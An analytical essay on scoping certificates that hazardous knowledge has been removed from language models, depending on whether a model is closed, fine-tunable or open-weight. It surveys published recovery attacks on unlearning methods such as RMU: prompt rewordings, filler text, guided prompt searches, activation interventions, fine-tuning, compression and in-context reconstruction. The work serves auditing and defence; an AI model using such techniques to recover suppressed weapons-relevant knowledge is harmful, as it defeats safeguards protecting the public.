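# How the way a model is released sets what a certificate of knowledge removal must cover

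## What a removal certificate claims, and how access enters the claim

Large language models learn some things from their training text that developers do not want passed on, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Developers can try to remove this knowledge or prevent the model from learning it in the first place. A removal certificate is a statement by an independent party, such as a regulator or auditor, that nobody can recover the named knowledge from the model beyond a set level, using stated operations and within a stated limit on effort.

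One view is that the scope of a removal certificate should depend on how the developer releases the model. Some developers let users only send text and read the reply. Others will also train the model further on a customer's data, and others publish the whole model for download. On this view, the removal would have to withstand prompting if the model is behind a text interface, a bounded amount of training if customers can train it, and any change if it can be downloaded.

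It is unclear whether any regulator or auditor issues such a certificate in late 2026. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) surveys research up to the middle of 2026 and concludes that the field cannot yet certify that any deployed model has lost the targeted knowledge rather than concealed it. It compares current tests to checking that a lock is engaged without trying to pick it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), a paper on removal that survives model compression, addresses one of its findings to practitioners and policymakers who rely on such methods for safety certification, so the idea of certifying removal has some acceptance, whatever its official status.

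### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. Shankar and colleagues describe knowledge as spread across the weights and entangled with other knowledge, so removing one subject tends to damage related ones.

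Prompting a model means giving it text to respond to, which leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning means training it further, usually on a small set of examples, which changes the weights. Someone who has the weights on their own machine can do both and many other things, such as deleting some of the weights, storing them at lower precision, or altering the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer).

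A model's deployment mode is the set of operations that the developer's release allows users to perform on it. A closed model runs on the provider's computers, and users can only send inputs and receive outputs. With a fine-tuning service, the provider also trains the model on the customer's data and hosts the result without handing over the weights. With open weights, anyone can download, run and change the model.

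### Taking knowledge out

A developer can filter the data before training, leaving out documents on the topic so that the model never learns it. The developer can also use unlearning, which means training or editing the finished model so that it loses the chosen knowledge. Retraining the model from scratch on filtered data would be ideal, but this costs too much for a large model, so unlearning methods try to get near the same result cheaply.

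Most of them work from two collections of text. The forget set covers the topic that is to go, and the retain set covers what the model should keep. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, treat the task as a search for the weights $w$ that make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

$$\min_{w}\; F(w) + \gamma R(w)$$

The forget loss $F$ is small when the model no longer does well on the forget set, and the retain loss $R$ is small when it still does well on the retain set. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much a loss of general ability counts against the gain in forgetting.

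*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), for example, introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which later researchers have attacked more than once. Its forget loss pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed, randomly chosen direction and makes them unusually large, so that later layers can do little with them. Its retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles, close to what they were.

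### The WMDP test

The same paper supplied WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the test that much of this research relies on. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The scorer counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so declining to answer does not by itself conceal the model's knowledge.

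A public test of how to build weapons would help people build them, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The score is therefore a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and they had some evidence that it is a fair one. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the public biology questions as on 122 others they had held back as too sensitive to print, both before and after unlearning. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help build weapons, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may still be unable to put the pieces together.

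RMU looked very good on this test. It cut Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The larger Yi-34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions. But RMU also damaged knowledge of related subjects, and the score on ordinary virology fell steeply.

### Suppression and removal

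A model may score low after unlearning either because the knowledge has left its weights or because the weights still hold it but it no longer appears in the outputs, which is called suppression. Telling the two apart requires a recovery attack, which is any attempt to get removed knowledge back out of a model by prompts, training or other changes.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to read the answers off the RMU models' activations. It did barely better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B at 29.9% on the biology questions, against 64.4% for the original. With full access to the model's internals, they intervened on its activations as it ran and raised the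 score to 64.7%. They changed no weights and so had almost no opportunity to teach the model anything, which means the knowledge must have been there all along and the classifier had missed it.

Based on cases like this, Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if there is even one way to recover significant accuracy without updating the weights, or by updating them on data that has little or nothing to do with the topic. Shankar and colleagues instead rank outcomes from suppression, through a state in which the model's internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but still present, to "true forgetting", where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. None of the methods they review achieves true forgetting.

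Both of these standards apply to the model itself, regardless of who uses it or what the provider lets them do. A certificate tied to access depends on those conditions, which sets it apart from most of the research on unlearning.

### The certificate in five parts

To make a claim that someone else could check, the issuer has to fix five things:

- the object $M$, which is the exact model or system that the certificate describes;
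- the topic $T$, together with the test that stands in for it;
- the permitted operations $O$, such as prompting alone, or prompting and fine-tuning;
- the attack budget $B$, a limit on effort, which the issuer can count in queries, examples, training steps, computation or money;
- the threshold $\tau$, the highest recovered score allowed.

Let $\mathcal{A}(O,B)$ be the set of all recovery attacks that use only operations in $O$ and cost no more than $B$, and let $s_T(a(M))$ be the score on the topic after attack $a$. The certificate then claims that

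$$\max_{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}(O,B)} s_T\big(a(M)\big) \;\le\; \tau .$$

A removal certificate is a claim that no one can recover a score above the threshold using only the permitted operations and staying within the budget. Asking the model the test questions in the ordinary way counts as an attack, the one that uses the least of the budget, so the model's everyday score can't exceed the threshold either.

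The maximum is hard to verify because it covers every attack that fits the description, including those nobody has thought of yet, while an auditor can only run attacks that exist. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that when testers try prompts, the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. A single attack that scores above $\tau$ refutes the certificate. Even if a hundred attacks stay below $\tau$, how much confidence they justify depends on how good they were.

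A certificate makes a more modest claim if it covers attacks only up to a stated budget. Li and colleagues ran an automated prompt search against the RMU version of Yi-34B for 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor, and got only gibberish. The same search had succeeded against the untreated model in under 50 steps. They tried one biology question and one cybersecurity question. An auditor who trusted the result could certify resistance only to that kind of search, and only up to that budget.

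The issuer's choice of unit also matters. Yan and colleagues study relearning, the recovery of removed knowledge through further training, and measure a model's resistance to it by the smallest change to the weights that brings the unwanted behaviour back. This measure suits someone designing an unlearning method, but it is less useful to an auditor of a fine-tuning service, because customers buy training by the example or by the step and the auditor may not know how far a given job moves the weights.

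A threshold of 25% would be too strict, because a model that had never seen the hazardous material could still rule out some wrong options from ordinary biology and score somewhat above chance. The score of a never-taught baseline, a comparable model that never saw the material, is a fairer threshold. The baseline is also useful when the budget allows training. An attacker who trains a model on the forbidden topic may be teaching it afresh, and only a comparison with the baseline can separate what the attack taught from what it uncovered. The formula counts the score either way, because the user still ends up with the knowledge.

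The score is also an imperfect measure of useful help. Łucki and colleagues found that the prompts that best restored an RMU model's test score did not necessarily restore its ability to hold a conversation, so a model can choose correct answers without being useful. *Forgetting That Sticks* limits its claims to multiple-choice questions and leaves open-ended answers to further validation. An issuer who wants $s_T$ to mean "useful help obtained" would need a test that asks for written answers.

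### The argument from access

The case for letting the scope of a certificate follow the deployment mode has three premises.

1. A removal certificate concerns what users can obtain from the model.
2. What users can obtain depends on the operations open to them.
3. The operations nest. Fine-tuning access contains prompting access, and weight access contains fine-tuning access.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a certificate need cover only the operations that the developer grants. A certificate issued for wider access is also valid for narrower access (Premise 3), so a developer who has passed the test for open weights does not have to take the test for a closed model.

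The nesting is the most straightforward of the three. A fine-tuning customer can prompt the model before and after the training job. Someone who holds the weights can run the same training job and also do things that a fine-tuning service does not offer. For example, *Forgetting That Sticks* reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the treated model to four bits per weight. People routinely compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, and doing so requires no hazardous data and need not involve any training. A standard for open weights that covered only fine-tuning would miss this failure.

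If $O_1 \subseteq O_2$ and the budget $B_1$ is no larger than $B_2$, then every attack in $\mathcal{A}(O_1,B_1)$ is also in $\mathcal{A}(O_2,B_2)$, so the maximum over the first set cannot exceed the maximum over the second. A certificate for wider access carries over to narrower access only if its budget is at least as large on every count. For example, a certificate for open weights that allows the attacker ten thousand training steps but only a hundred prompts does not cover a closed model whose users can send millions of prompts, even though weight access is wider.

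Premise 2 is hard to deny, but the conclusion replaces "open to users" with "granted by the developer". The two differ if the weights leak or the developer later widens access.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 1. Someone who thinks a removal certificate should vouch for removal, in the sense used in the previous pages, will say that access is irrelevant because it does not change whether the weights hold the knowledge. Shankar and colleagues come close to this view. They accept that a defence is only as good as the class of attacker it has been tested against, and that the choice of method should depend on how the model is deployed. Yet for hazardous knowledge they set true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defence, even though the attackers they list for that case range from people who can only send prompts to people who hold the weights. Łucki and colleagues similarly argue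 that tests of outputs alone are not suitable for judging unlearning.

The reply is that a regulator who worries about weapons cares whether help reaches a person who might use it, and suppression that no user can undo prevents that just as well as removal does. This seems right, but it leaves open whether anyone can be confident that users will not undo the suppression while the knowledge remains in the weights. For closed models, that depends on how much evidence tests with prompts can provide.

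The scoping also has precedents. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning after unlearning lay outside their threat model (the attacker they set out to stop), since the provider of a closed model can apply unlearning immediately before serving it. They added that their work did not address relearning in open models. Łucki and colleagues pointed out that they themselves had assumed full access to the weights, whereas RMU's designers had assumed none. The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to once the operations are written into the claim. RMU's designers were defending a claim with a small $O$, and much of what Łucki and colleagues refuted was a claim with a large one. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) draws a similar line by treating relearning as a problem for both open models and proprietary models that customers can fine-tune.

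### The weights or the whole system

A certificate carries over from wider to narrower access only if the object $M$ stays the same, and with hosted models it may not. Users of a closed model reach the weights only through the provider's system, which may also filter prompts and replies and monitor accounts. An auditor could reasonably certify that whole system, since it is what users interact with. Once the weights are open, the auditor can certify only the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run them without the provider's filters.

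Łucki and colleagues excluded one technique from their tests even though it had outperformed RMU. It filtered prompts before they reached the model and left the weights unchanged, so it did not meet their definition of unlearning. Such a filter would be a good candidate for a certificate on a hosted system, but it would be worthless for one on open weights, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

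Li and colleagues suggest that a provider that offers fine-tuning can unlearn the hazardous topic after the customer's training finishes and before the customer can use the model. The certificate then covers a procedure in which the customer trains the model, the provider unlearns the topic, and the provider serves the result. An auditor who tested only the weights from before the customer's training would be testing a model that no customer uses.

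A certificate on a hosted system therefore does not carry over to the weights inside it, but a certificate on the weights does carry over to a system built around them, as long as the provider has only added restrictions. If the provider has attached a search engine, the system may supply from the web what the weights no longer contain. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, argues that people who use methods that work only through a model's interface, such as prompts and filters, should report whether they are claiming suppression at the point of deployment, control of access, or actual removal. It is fair to ask the same of whoever fills in $M$ on a certificate.

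### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. A model scores 65% on a biology test like WMDP before removal and 28% after it. The model after removal scores 31% under the best prompts, 52% after a small fine-tune, and 64% after a large one. The issuer has set the threshold at 35%.

| What the attacker may do | Recovered score | Result at a 35% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts | 31% | Pass |
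| Send prompts and run a small fine-tune | 52% | Fail |
| Change the weights in any way, including a large fine-tune | at least 64% | Fail |

The model qualifies for a certificate only as a closed model. The fall from 65% to 28% does not show this limit by itself. Of the 37 points that removal took away, prompts restore 3, the small fine-tune 24 and the large one 36. The entry in the last row says "at least" because a person with the weights could try other attacks besides a large fine-tune. One attack above the threshold is enough for a failing grade, but a pass in that row would have required an argument about all the other attacks.

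The issuer could make the fine-tuning certificate valid by raising the threshold to 55%, but it would then remain valid even if a customer recovered nearly two thirds of what the developer had removed. Alternatively, the issuer could reduce the budget to less than the small fine-tune uses, but this helps only if the service actually enforces the lower limit.

Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, then ran five attacks through the models' inputs and six that tampered with their weights or activations. Some of the input attacks used the weights to search for prompts, which an ordinary user of a closed model could not do. Unlearning with a method called RMU had lowered the model's score on the biology questions from 70% to 26%. The best input attack raised it to 34%, and the best tampering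 attack raised it to 57%. At the invented threshold of 35%, six of the eight treated models pass against input attacks and none passes against tampering. The model that came closest to passing against tampering, at 36%, was treated with a method called TAR and had lost most of its ability to write fluently. Attacks beyond the eleven tested could raise the scores further.

On their untreated model, the best input attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%, although tampering requires wider access. Premise 3 still holds, because it concerns what each kind of access permits, and someone with the weights can also use the input attack. But an auditor who certifies open weights has to run input attacks as well as tampering attacks, or the recovered score may be too low.

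## Closed models: robustness to prompting

A removal certificate for a closed model has to cover every series of inputs that a user could send within the budget. An attacker usually works step by step, reading each reply before choosing the next prompt. If $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the prompts so far and $y_1,\dots,y_t$ are the replies, an attack $a$ is a rule for choosing the next prompt:

$$x_{t+1} = a(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_t, y_t;\; k)$$

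The letter $k$ stands for what the attacker knew at the start. The attacker can send at most $n$ prompts per test question before committing to one answer. The model meets the standard if no such strategy answers more than the threshold share $\tau$ of the questions correctly.

The attacker's starting knowledge has to exclude the answers, because someone who knows the answer can hint at it in the prompt. The single final answer stops luck from counting as knowledge. Someone who guesses blindly ten times at a question with four options will hit the right one at least once 94% of the time, but without an answer key they can't tell which guess it was. (Someone with a laboratory might be able to try out several candidates, so a strict issuer could allow a short list.)

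A limit on prompts does not limit the computation an attacker can do without querying the model. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) searched for text that would bring back forgotten facts when added to a question. They ran the search on the original model, from before unlearning, and then used the text on the unlearned one. It recovered knowledge in 55.2% of the questions. The largest gain over plain questions in any of their settings was about 15 percentage points, which suggests that plain questions already recovered much of this. Even so, the search used no queries to the model under attack, so the budget also needs a figure for computation on the attacker's own machines. A provider that has never released the original model prevents this attack, unless a similar open model works equally well for the search.

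### What a service lets users send

Even a plain text box allows a good deal. Users can rephrase a question, translate it or set it inside a story, and they can carry on over several turns. Providers may then add other features:

- room for worked examples, so that the user can show the model several answered questions before the real one;
- repeated sampling, where the service picks words with some randomness and the user asks the same thing many times, which *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark, counts as a recovery method in its own right;
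- token probabilities, the chance the model gave to each candidate word, which show a user whether a new prompt is getting warmer before the visible answer changes;
- images, which can carry a question that never passes through the text box;
- long documents, which let the user put whole textbook chapters in front of the model;
- web search and other tools, which let the system fetch material that neither the user nor the model had.

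Each of these adds operations to the set $O$ in the certificate, so none of them can lower the highest recoverable score. Unlike the others, the last two bring in knowledge from outside the model. An issuer who certifies a model as "robust to prompting" without listing the features has not specified $O$.

It is hard to tell in advance how much an API feature matters. Token probabilities were little help in reading off answers a model would not give openly, but the most successful prompt search so far used them as a guide.

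### Prompt-only tests

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) ran an early set of such tests. They treated Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RMU and LLMU, which trains the model to predict the hazardous text badly. They asked the WMDP questions in the ordinary way, then after five answered examples from another subject, and then in rewordings such as a poem, a translation or a version without technical terms.

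One model's score on the biology questions rose from 3.0% to 37.4%. The reported increase of 1,150% overstates the change because the starting score was far below the 25% that guessing would give. It was that low because any reply other than one of the four letters was marked wrong, and treated models often produce gibberish.

Each model's answer rate can be calculated from the reported figures. Llama treated with LLMU answered about 5% of the questions at first and about 77% after translation. It got nearly half of those right, so it clearly still had some of the knowledge. The answer rate of Zephyr treated with RMU also rose, from about 37% to about 78%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 39% to 35%, so the prompts mostly got this model to pick a letter.

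Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, came to the same view of many earlier recoveries. They tested eight unlearning methods on versions of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3, using similar rewordings and adding unrelated filler text before the question. To keep answer format from distorting the results, they scored unreadable replies at 25%, the expected score from guessing, and also read answers from the token probabilities. The two measures mostly agreed.

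Rewording the prompts made little difference to seven of the eight removal methods. The exception was ELM. Filler text in one of the three languages tested raised the score of Zephyr treated with ELM from about 30% to 57.3%, most of the way back to the untreated model's 66.5%. Four of the other seven methods also reduced the model's general ability, so part of their resistance to rewording may come from that damage.

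| Study | Model and method | Untreated | After removal | Best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Stickland | Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 22.0% |
| Doshi and Stickland | Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 27.4% |
| Doshi and Stickland | Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% |
| Doshi and Stickland | Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | no useful recovery |
| Jang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.5% | about 30% | no comparable gain |
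| Jang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, ELM | 66.5% | about 30% | 57.3% |

In these two studies, people wrote the types of prompt in advance. In more recent tests, a second model writes and refines the prompts. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had a small open model propose prompts for each question, kept the ones that made the right answer most probable, and had the model revise those, for up to 4,220 prompts per question. They ran this search on 100 WMDP biology questions against six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared it with 1,000 attempts without feedback.

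| Method | What the unlearning does | Plain question | 1,000 tries | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL | Trains the model to reply "I don't know" | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL | Trains the model on its own predictions with the forbidden words marked down | 26% | 51% | 85% |
| IDKDPO | Trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the old answer | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| NPO | Penalises the old answers, measured against the original model | 25% | 44% | 60% |
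| SimNPO | Does the same without the original model as a reference | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| GradDiff | Worsens predictions on the forget set while keeping those on the retain set | 21% | 24% | 31% |

The scores may overstate how badly four of the six methods fail. Two of the scores are higher than the 70% that Che and colleagues measured for the same model with no unlearning. Restoring lost knowledge can't easily explain that, even allowing for a different selection of questions. The likely explanation is that the model writing the prompts could see the correct answer, and the search counted a question as recovered once any prompt produced that answer. This attacker falls outside the standard defined above. The comparison also lacks a never-taught baseline, which would have shown how much of the score the search could produce on its own.

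Even with access to the answers and thousands of attempts, the search raised the scores of GradDiff and SimNPO only a little above chance. This is good evidence that they are robust, because the attacker had unfair help. For the same reason, a high score is only weak evidence that a method is not robust.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of search on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The knowledge to be removed came from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Four unlearning methods did well on the usual tests, but the search recovered the targeted facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for the untreated model. Plain translations into seven languages recovered only 2.95%.

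On TOFU, Rybak and colleagues got between 16.5% and 60% for the same four methods. The two studies used different models and numbers of forgotten authors, and they also defined success differently. Both teams had a model grade each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the answer it gave away. Gupta and colleagues counted anything above 0.2 as a leak, whereas in Rybak and colleagues' study, replies graded around 0.8 counted as safe. When people checked ten of the verdicts reached under the looser rule, they agreed with seven. An issuer who moves from multiple-choice questions to written answers would have to decide how much of an answer counts as a leak, because that threshold could determine whether a model passes.

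Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models released in 2023 and 2024. A more recent paper, *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026), tests a Gemma 4 model that accepts images, though the knowledge it removes is private information. Its attacks are adversarial prompts, questions in an image and repeated sampling. The most robust method let through 8.79% of attacks on average, but it left the model with a general ability score of only 35.12 out of 100. None of these studies tests a large commercial model behind its real interface, so their results are better evidence about the methods than about any service now in use.

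### Prompts that nobody has tried

Prompt tests can show that a model fails the standard, but not that it meets it. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe. Weak spots can also be in unexpected places. An auditor who happened to leave one language out of the filler tests would have passed ELM. Real test suites are often narrow, too. *Cascade* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, tests for direct extraction of a forgotten fact using three fixed sentences wrapped around the question.

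There is some reason to expect untried prompts to work. Shankar and colleagues cite experiments by Łucki and co-authors as evidence that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge, much as safety training does.

Che and colleagues propose that auditors attack a closed model by changing its weights and activations, which no user can do, and treat the result as a guide to how well the model would withstand prompts that nobody has thought of. Engineers similarly design a building for heavier loads than it should ever carry.

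The tests of this idea used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mostly snapshots taken at eight points during training with each of the eight unlearning methods. Of the six tampering attacks, two altered the model's internal values, one deleted some of its weights, one fine-tuned it on unrelated text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. Of the five input attacks, three were automated searches over strings of text, one had another model revise the prompts, and one was written by a person. The input attacks used prompts meant to work across all questions, so that success would reflect what the model knew and not a prompt that forced one particular answer. This makes their scores easier to interpret than those from *REBEL*.

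Fine-tuning on biology papers gave an approximate upper bound on how well input attacks did. The better of the two fine-tuning versions did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers then tried an attack that the UK government's AI Security Institute had withheld from the defence developers. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The fine-tuning also needed little data and computation, using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps.

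The milder forms of tampering predicted the success of input attacks better. Deleting weights, fine-tuning on unrelated text and disturbing the internal values tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks. The link was weaker for the institute's attack, where it held for deleting weights and for unrelated fine-tuning. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the worst input attack modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of all eleven attacks, so the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses.

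Rybak and colleagues appear to contradict this. They found that NPO and SimNPO models relearned hazardous biology at a similar pace, but their search recovered 60% from one and 33% from the other. They conclude that relearning does not reliably rank methods by how well they resist prompts. But Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the hazardous subject behaved differently from the other attacks. Such fine-tuning can provide a fair upper limit even if it ranks methods poorly, so the two studies are compatible if an auditor uses it only as a limit.

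A closed model should not have to pass tampering tests, because its users cannot tamper with it. If the threshold applied to the tampered score, almost no model would pass. Representation rerouting, the method that did best overall in the comparison, had a score of 26%. The best input attack raised that only to 28%, but tampering raised it to 66%. Failing a closed model for its tampered score would hold it to the standard for open weights, and there would then be no point in grading certificates by access.

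It makes more sense to require tampering tests and treat the results as evidence about robustness to prompting. If a model still scores low on the hazardous subject after being fine-tuned on it, the auditor can be fairly confident that prompts won't raise the score much. If the score stays low under prompting but jumps when someone deletes a few weights or trains the model on unrelated text, the auditor has reason to search longer for prompts that work before signing the certificate. The certificate only has to cover what users can do, but the auditor needs the weights to run these tests, even though users never get them.

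The limit is also only an observed pattern. The institute's attack exceeded it for five of the 65 models, all of which came from one base model, and Che and colleagues warn that tampering and prompting may work through different mechanisms. A similar experiment tested attacks meant to make nine other models comply with harmful requests. Eight of them had been trained to refuse such requests and the ninth to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

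The objection is also weaker for closed models, because if someone finds a working prompt after certification, the provider can block it or retrain the model for every user at once. Nobody can do that for weights that people have already downloaded. A small remaining risk from untried prompts is therefore easier to accept, as long as the provider learns about any prompt that works.

### Knowledge that comes in with the prompt

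Suppose that removal worked perfectly and no prompt could bring the knowledge back out of the weights. A user could still put it in. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this undermines unlearning as a way to control what a model does. Language models can learn a task or a concept from the text in front of them, without any change to their weights. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, they expect that a suitable context restores the old behaviour:

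$$\hat{M}(\text{context} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer then removes everything about tigers. The model retains what it learned about cats, size and stripes, so a user who describes a big striped cat, under any name, can get it to reason about tigers again. The developer could remove stripes as well, but then the model could no longer reason properly about zebras. Similarly, a model that can help with school chemistry has much of the knowledge needed for a dangerous recipe.

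The argument also applies to a model that never saw the material, since it can read a description as well as any other model, so better unlearning would not help. The paper contains no experiments, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without hazardous documents, found that the models could answer when given such documents.

How much hazardous material in the prompt weakens the standard depends on who supplies it. A user who pastes in a paper on the forbidden topic already has the paper. The model may explain it, connect it with other sources or spot a mistake, which could help a weapons project a lot. But that help comes from general reading and reasoning ability, which no one claimed to have removed. An issuer can handle this case by excluding hazardous documents from the attacker's starting knowledge $k$, or by giving the same documents to a baseline model that was never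 taught the topic and certifying that the treated model does no better. The certificate stays true in both cases, but it covers less than a regulator may have hoped for.

The tiger case is less clear, because the user supplies only a few harmless facts and the model works out the rest. Shumailov and colleagues ask who is then responsible for the result but leave the question open. For a certificate, it seems right to count this as recovery, because the user started without the knowledge and got it from the model. The tests should therefore include prompts that build up a topic from its parts, since fixed rewordings of exam questions do not cover this.

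The objection succeeds when the model has web search, because the user brings nothing and the provider's own system fetches the document for the model to explain. The certificate's formula counts the score the model gets this way. For a system with open search, removing knowledge from the weights can be at most one part of what the issuer certifies. The issuer could certify the model with search off, which would be accurate but of little interest to anyone who uses the service with search on. Or the provider could screen what the search tool returns and what the model then writes. Shumailov and colleagues also conclude that unlearning must be combined with filtering, but they doubt that filters can be complete, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

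### Filters instead of removal

A closed service that needs filters anyway may not need removal too. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared filtering with removal for users who can reach a model only through its interface. Their simple filter for the WMDP questions prompted a small, older model, Llama-2-7B, to judge whether each question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If the output was no, they instructed the main model to give a random wrong answer.

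| Zephyr-7B with | WMDP biology | College virology | MMLU | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 63.7% | 52.4% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 48.2% | 56.6% | 6.48 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 25.9% | 57.1% | 7.10 |

RMU lowered the biology score 84% of the way from its original level to guessing, and the filter lowered it 42% of the way. On this evidence, removal suppresses the topic much better than the filter does, but RMU also reduced the score on ordinary virology to the level of guessing, while the filter left it almost unchanged.

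The test also puts output filters at a disadvantage, because the reply to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which doesn't reveal the topic. On TOFU, where replies are sentences, GPT-4 as an output filter blocked between 92% and 98% of the answers about forgotten authors and let through more than 99% of the others. A provider in 2026 could build a far better filter than one made from a 2023 model and a one-line instruction.

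Thaker and colleagues assumed that users ask plain questions and do not try to get around the filter, but the standard for a closed model concerns users who do. The filter's 47.5% and RMU's 31.2% are therefore only lower bounds on what a determined user would recover. Other researchers have broken filters, though Thaker and colleagues fairly point out that nobody had shown fine-tuned unlearning to be harder to break.

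Removal adds most when it and the filter fail on different prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter misses one attack in ten and the treated model also fails on one in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets through both. If the same attacks defeat both, for instance rewordings without technical terms, one in ten gets through and removal has added nothing. None of the prompt studies above measures this overlap, but an auditor could do so by running the same attacks on the system with the filter alone, with removal alone and with both. Removal also stays in place if the filter breaks down, someone switches it off by mistake or a thief takes the weights.

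Knowledge removal can make a model answer harmless questions badly, a problem that filters mostly avoid. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed that a single word from the forget set can be enough to disrupt a closed model's answer to a user's harmless question. They explain this by comparing unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, since the training teaches the model to respond badly whenever certain words appear. Adding a little random noise to the model's internal values during unlearning reduced the problem.

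For a closed service without fine-tuning, a provider could reasonably rely on filters alone if they hold up under attack as well as removal does. An auditor could certify what users can obtain from such a system, but should not call the result a removal certificate, because the model behind the filters still has all of the knowledge.

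## Fine-tuning services: robustness to bounded training

A removal certificate for a fine-tuning service has to cover any training job the provider would accept, followed by any series of prompts that the standard for closed models covers.

The provider runs the training itself, so it can restrict it at several points:

- before training, it can screen the uploaded examples and reject some of them;
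- it can limit the size of a job, in examples or in passes through the examples (engineers call one pass an epoch);
- it can let the training change only a small part of the model;
- after training, it can test the new model and refuse to serve it.

A common way to restrict the change is to freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns becomes $W + UV$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns and $V$ only $r$ rows. Training then adjusts $r(d+m)$ numbers instead of $dm$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $r = 16$, that is 131,072 numbers out of 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

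OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lets customers set the number of passes over the training data, the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each change to its weights) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how large each change is. Customers also choose whether the model learns to imitate example answers, to prefer one answer over another, or to earn a high score from a grading program they supply. With a grading program, the model is trained on answers it wrote itself, so it trains on more text than the customer uploads.

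### The services on offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. Those that had not used a tuned model for 60 days lost access on July 2, and nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job from January 6, 2027. Customers can keep using the models they have tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying models, so a certificate would have to cover those tuned models even after the last training job.

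Until then, a job needs at least 10 examples, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, which recommends starting with 50. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* sets a maximum of 50,000 examples that contain images, and OpenAI scans those images before training. After the job, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, such as threats, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers fail in any one category.

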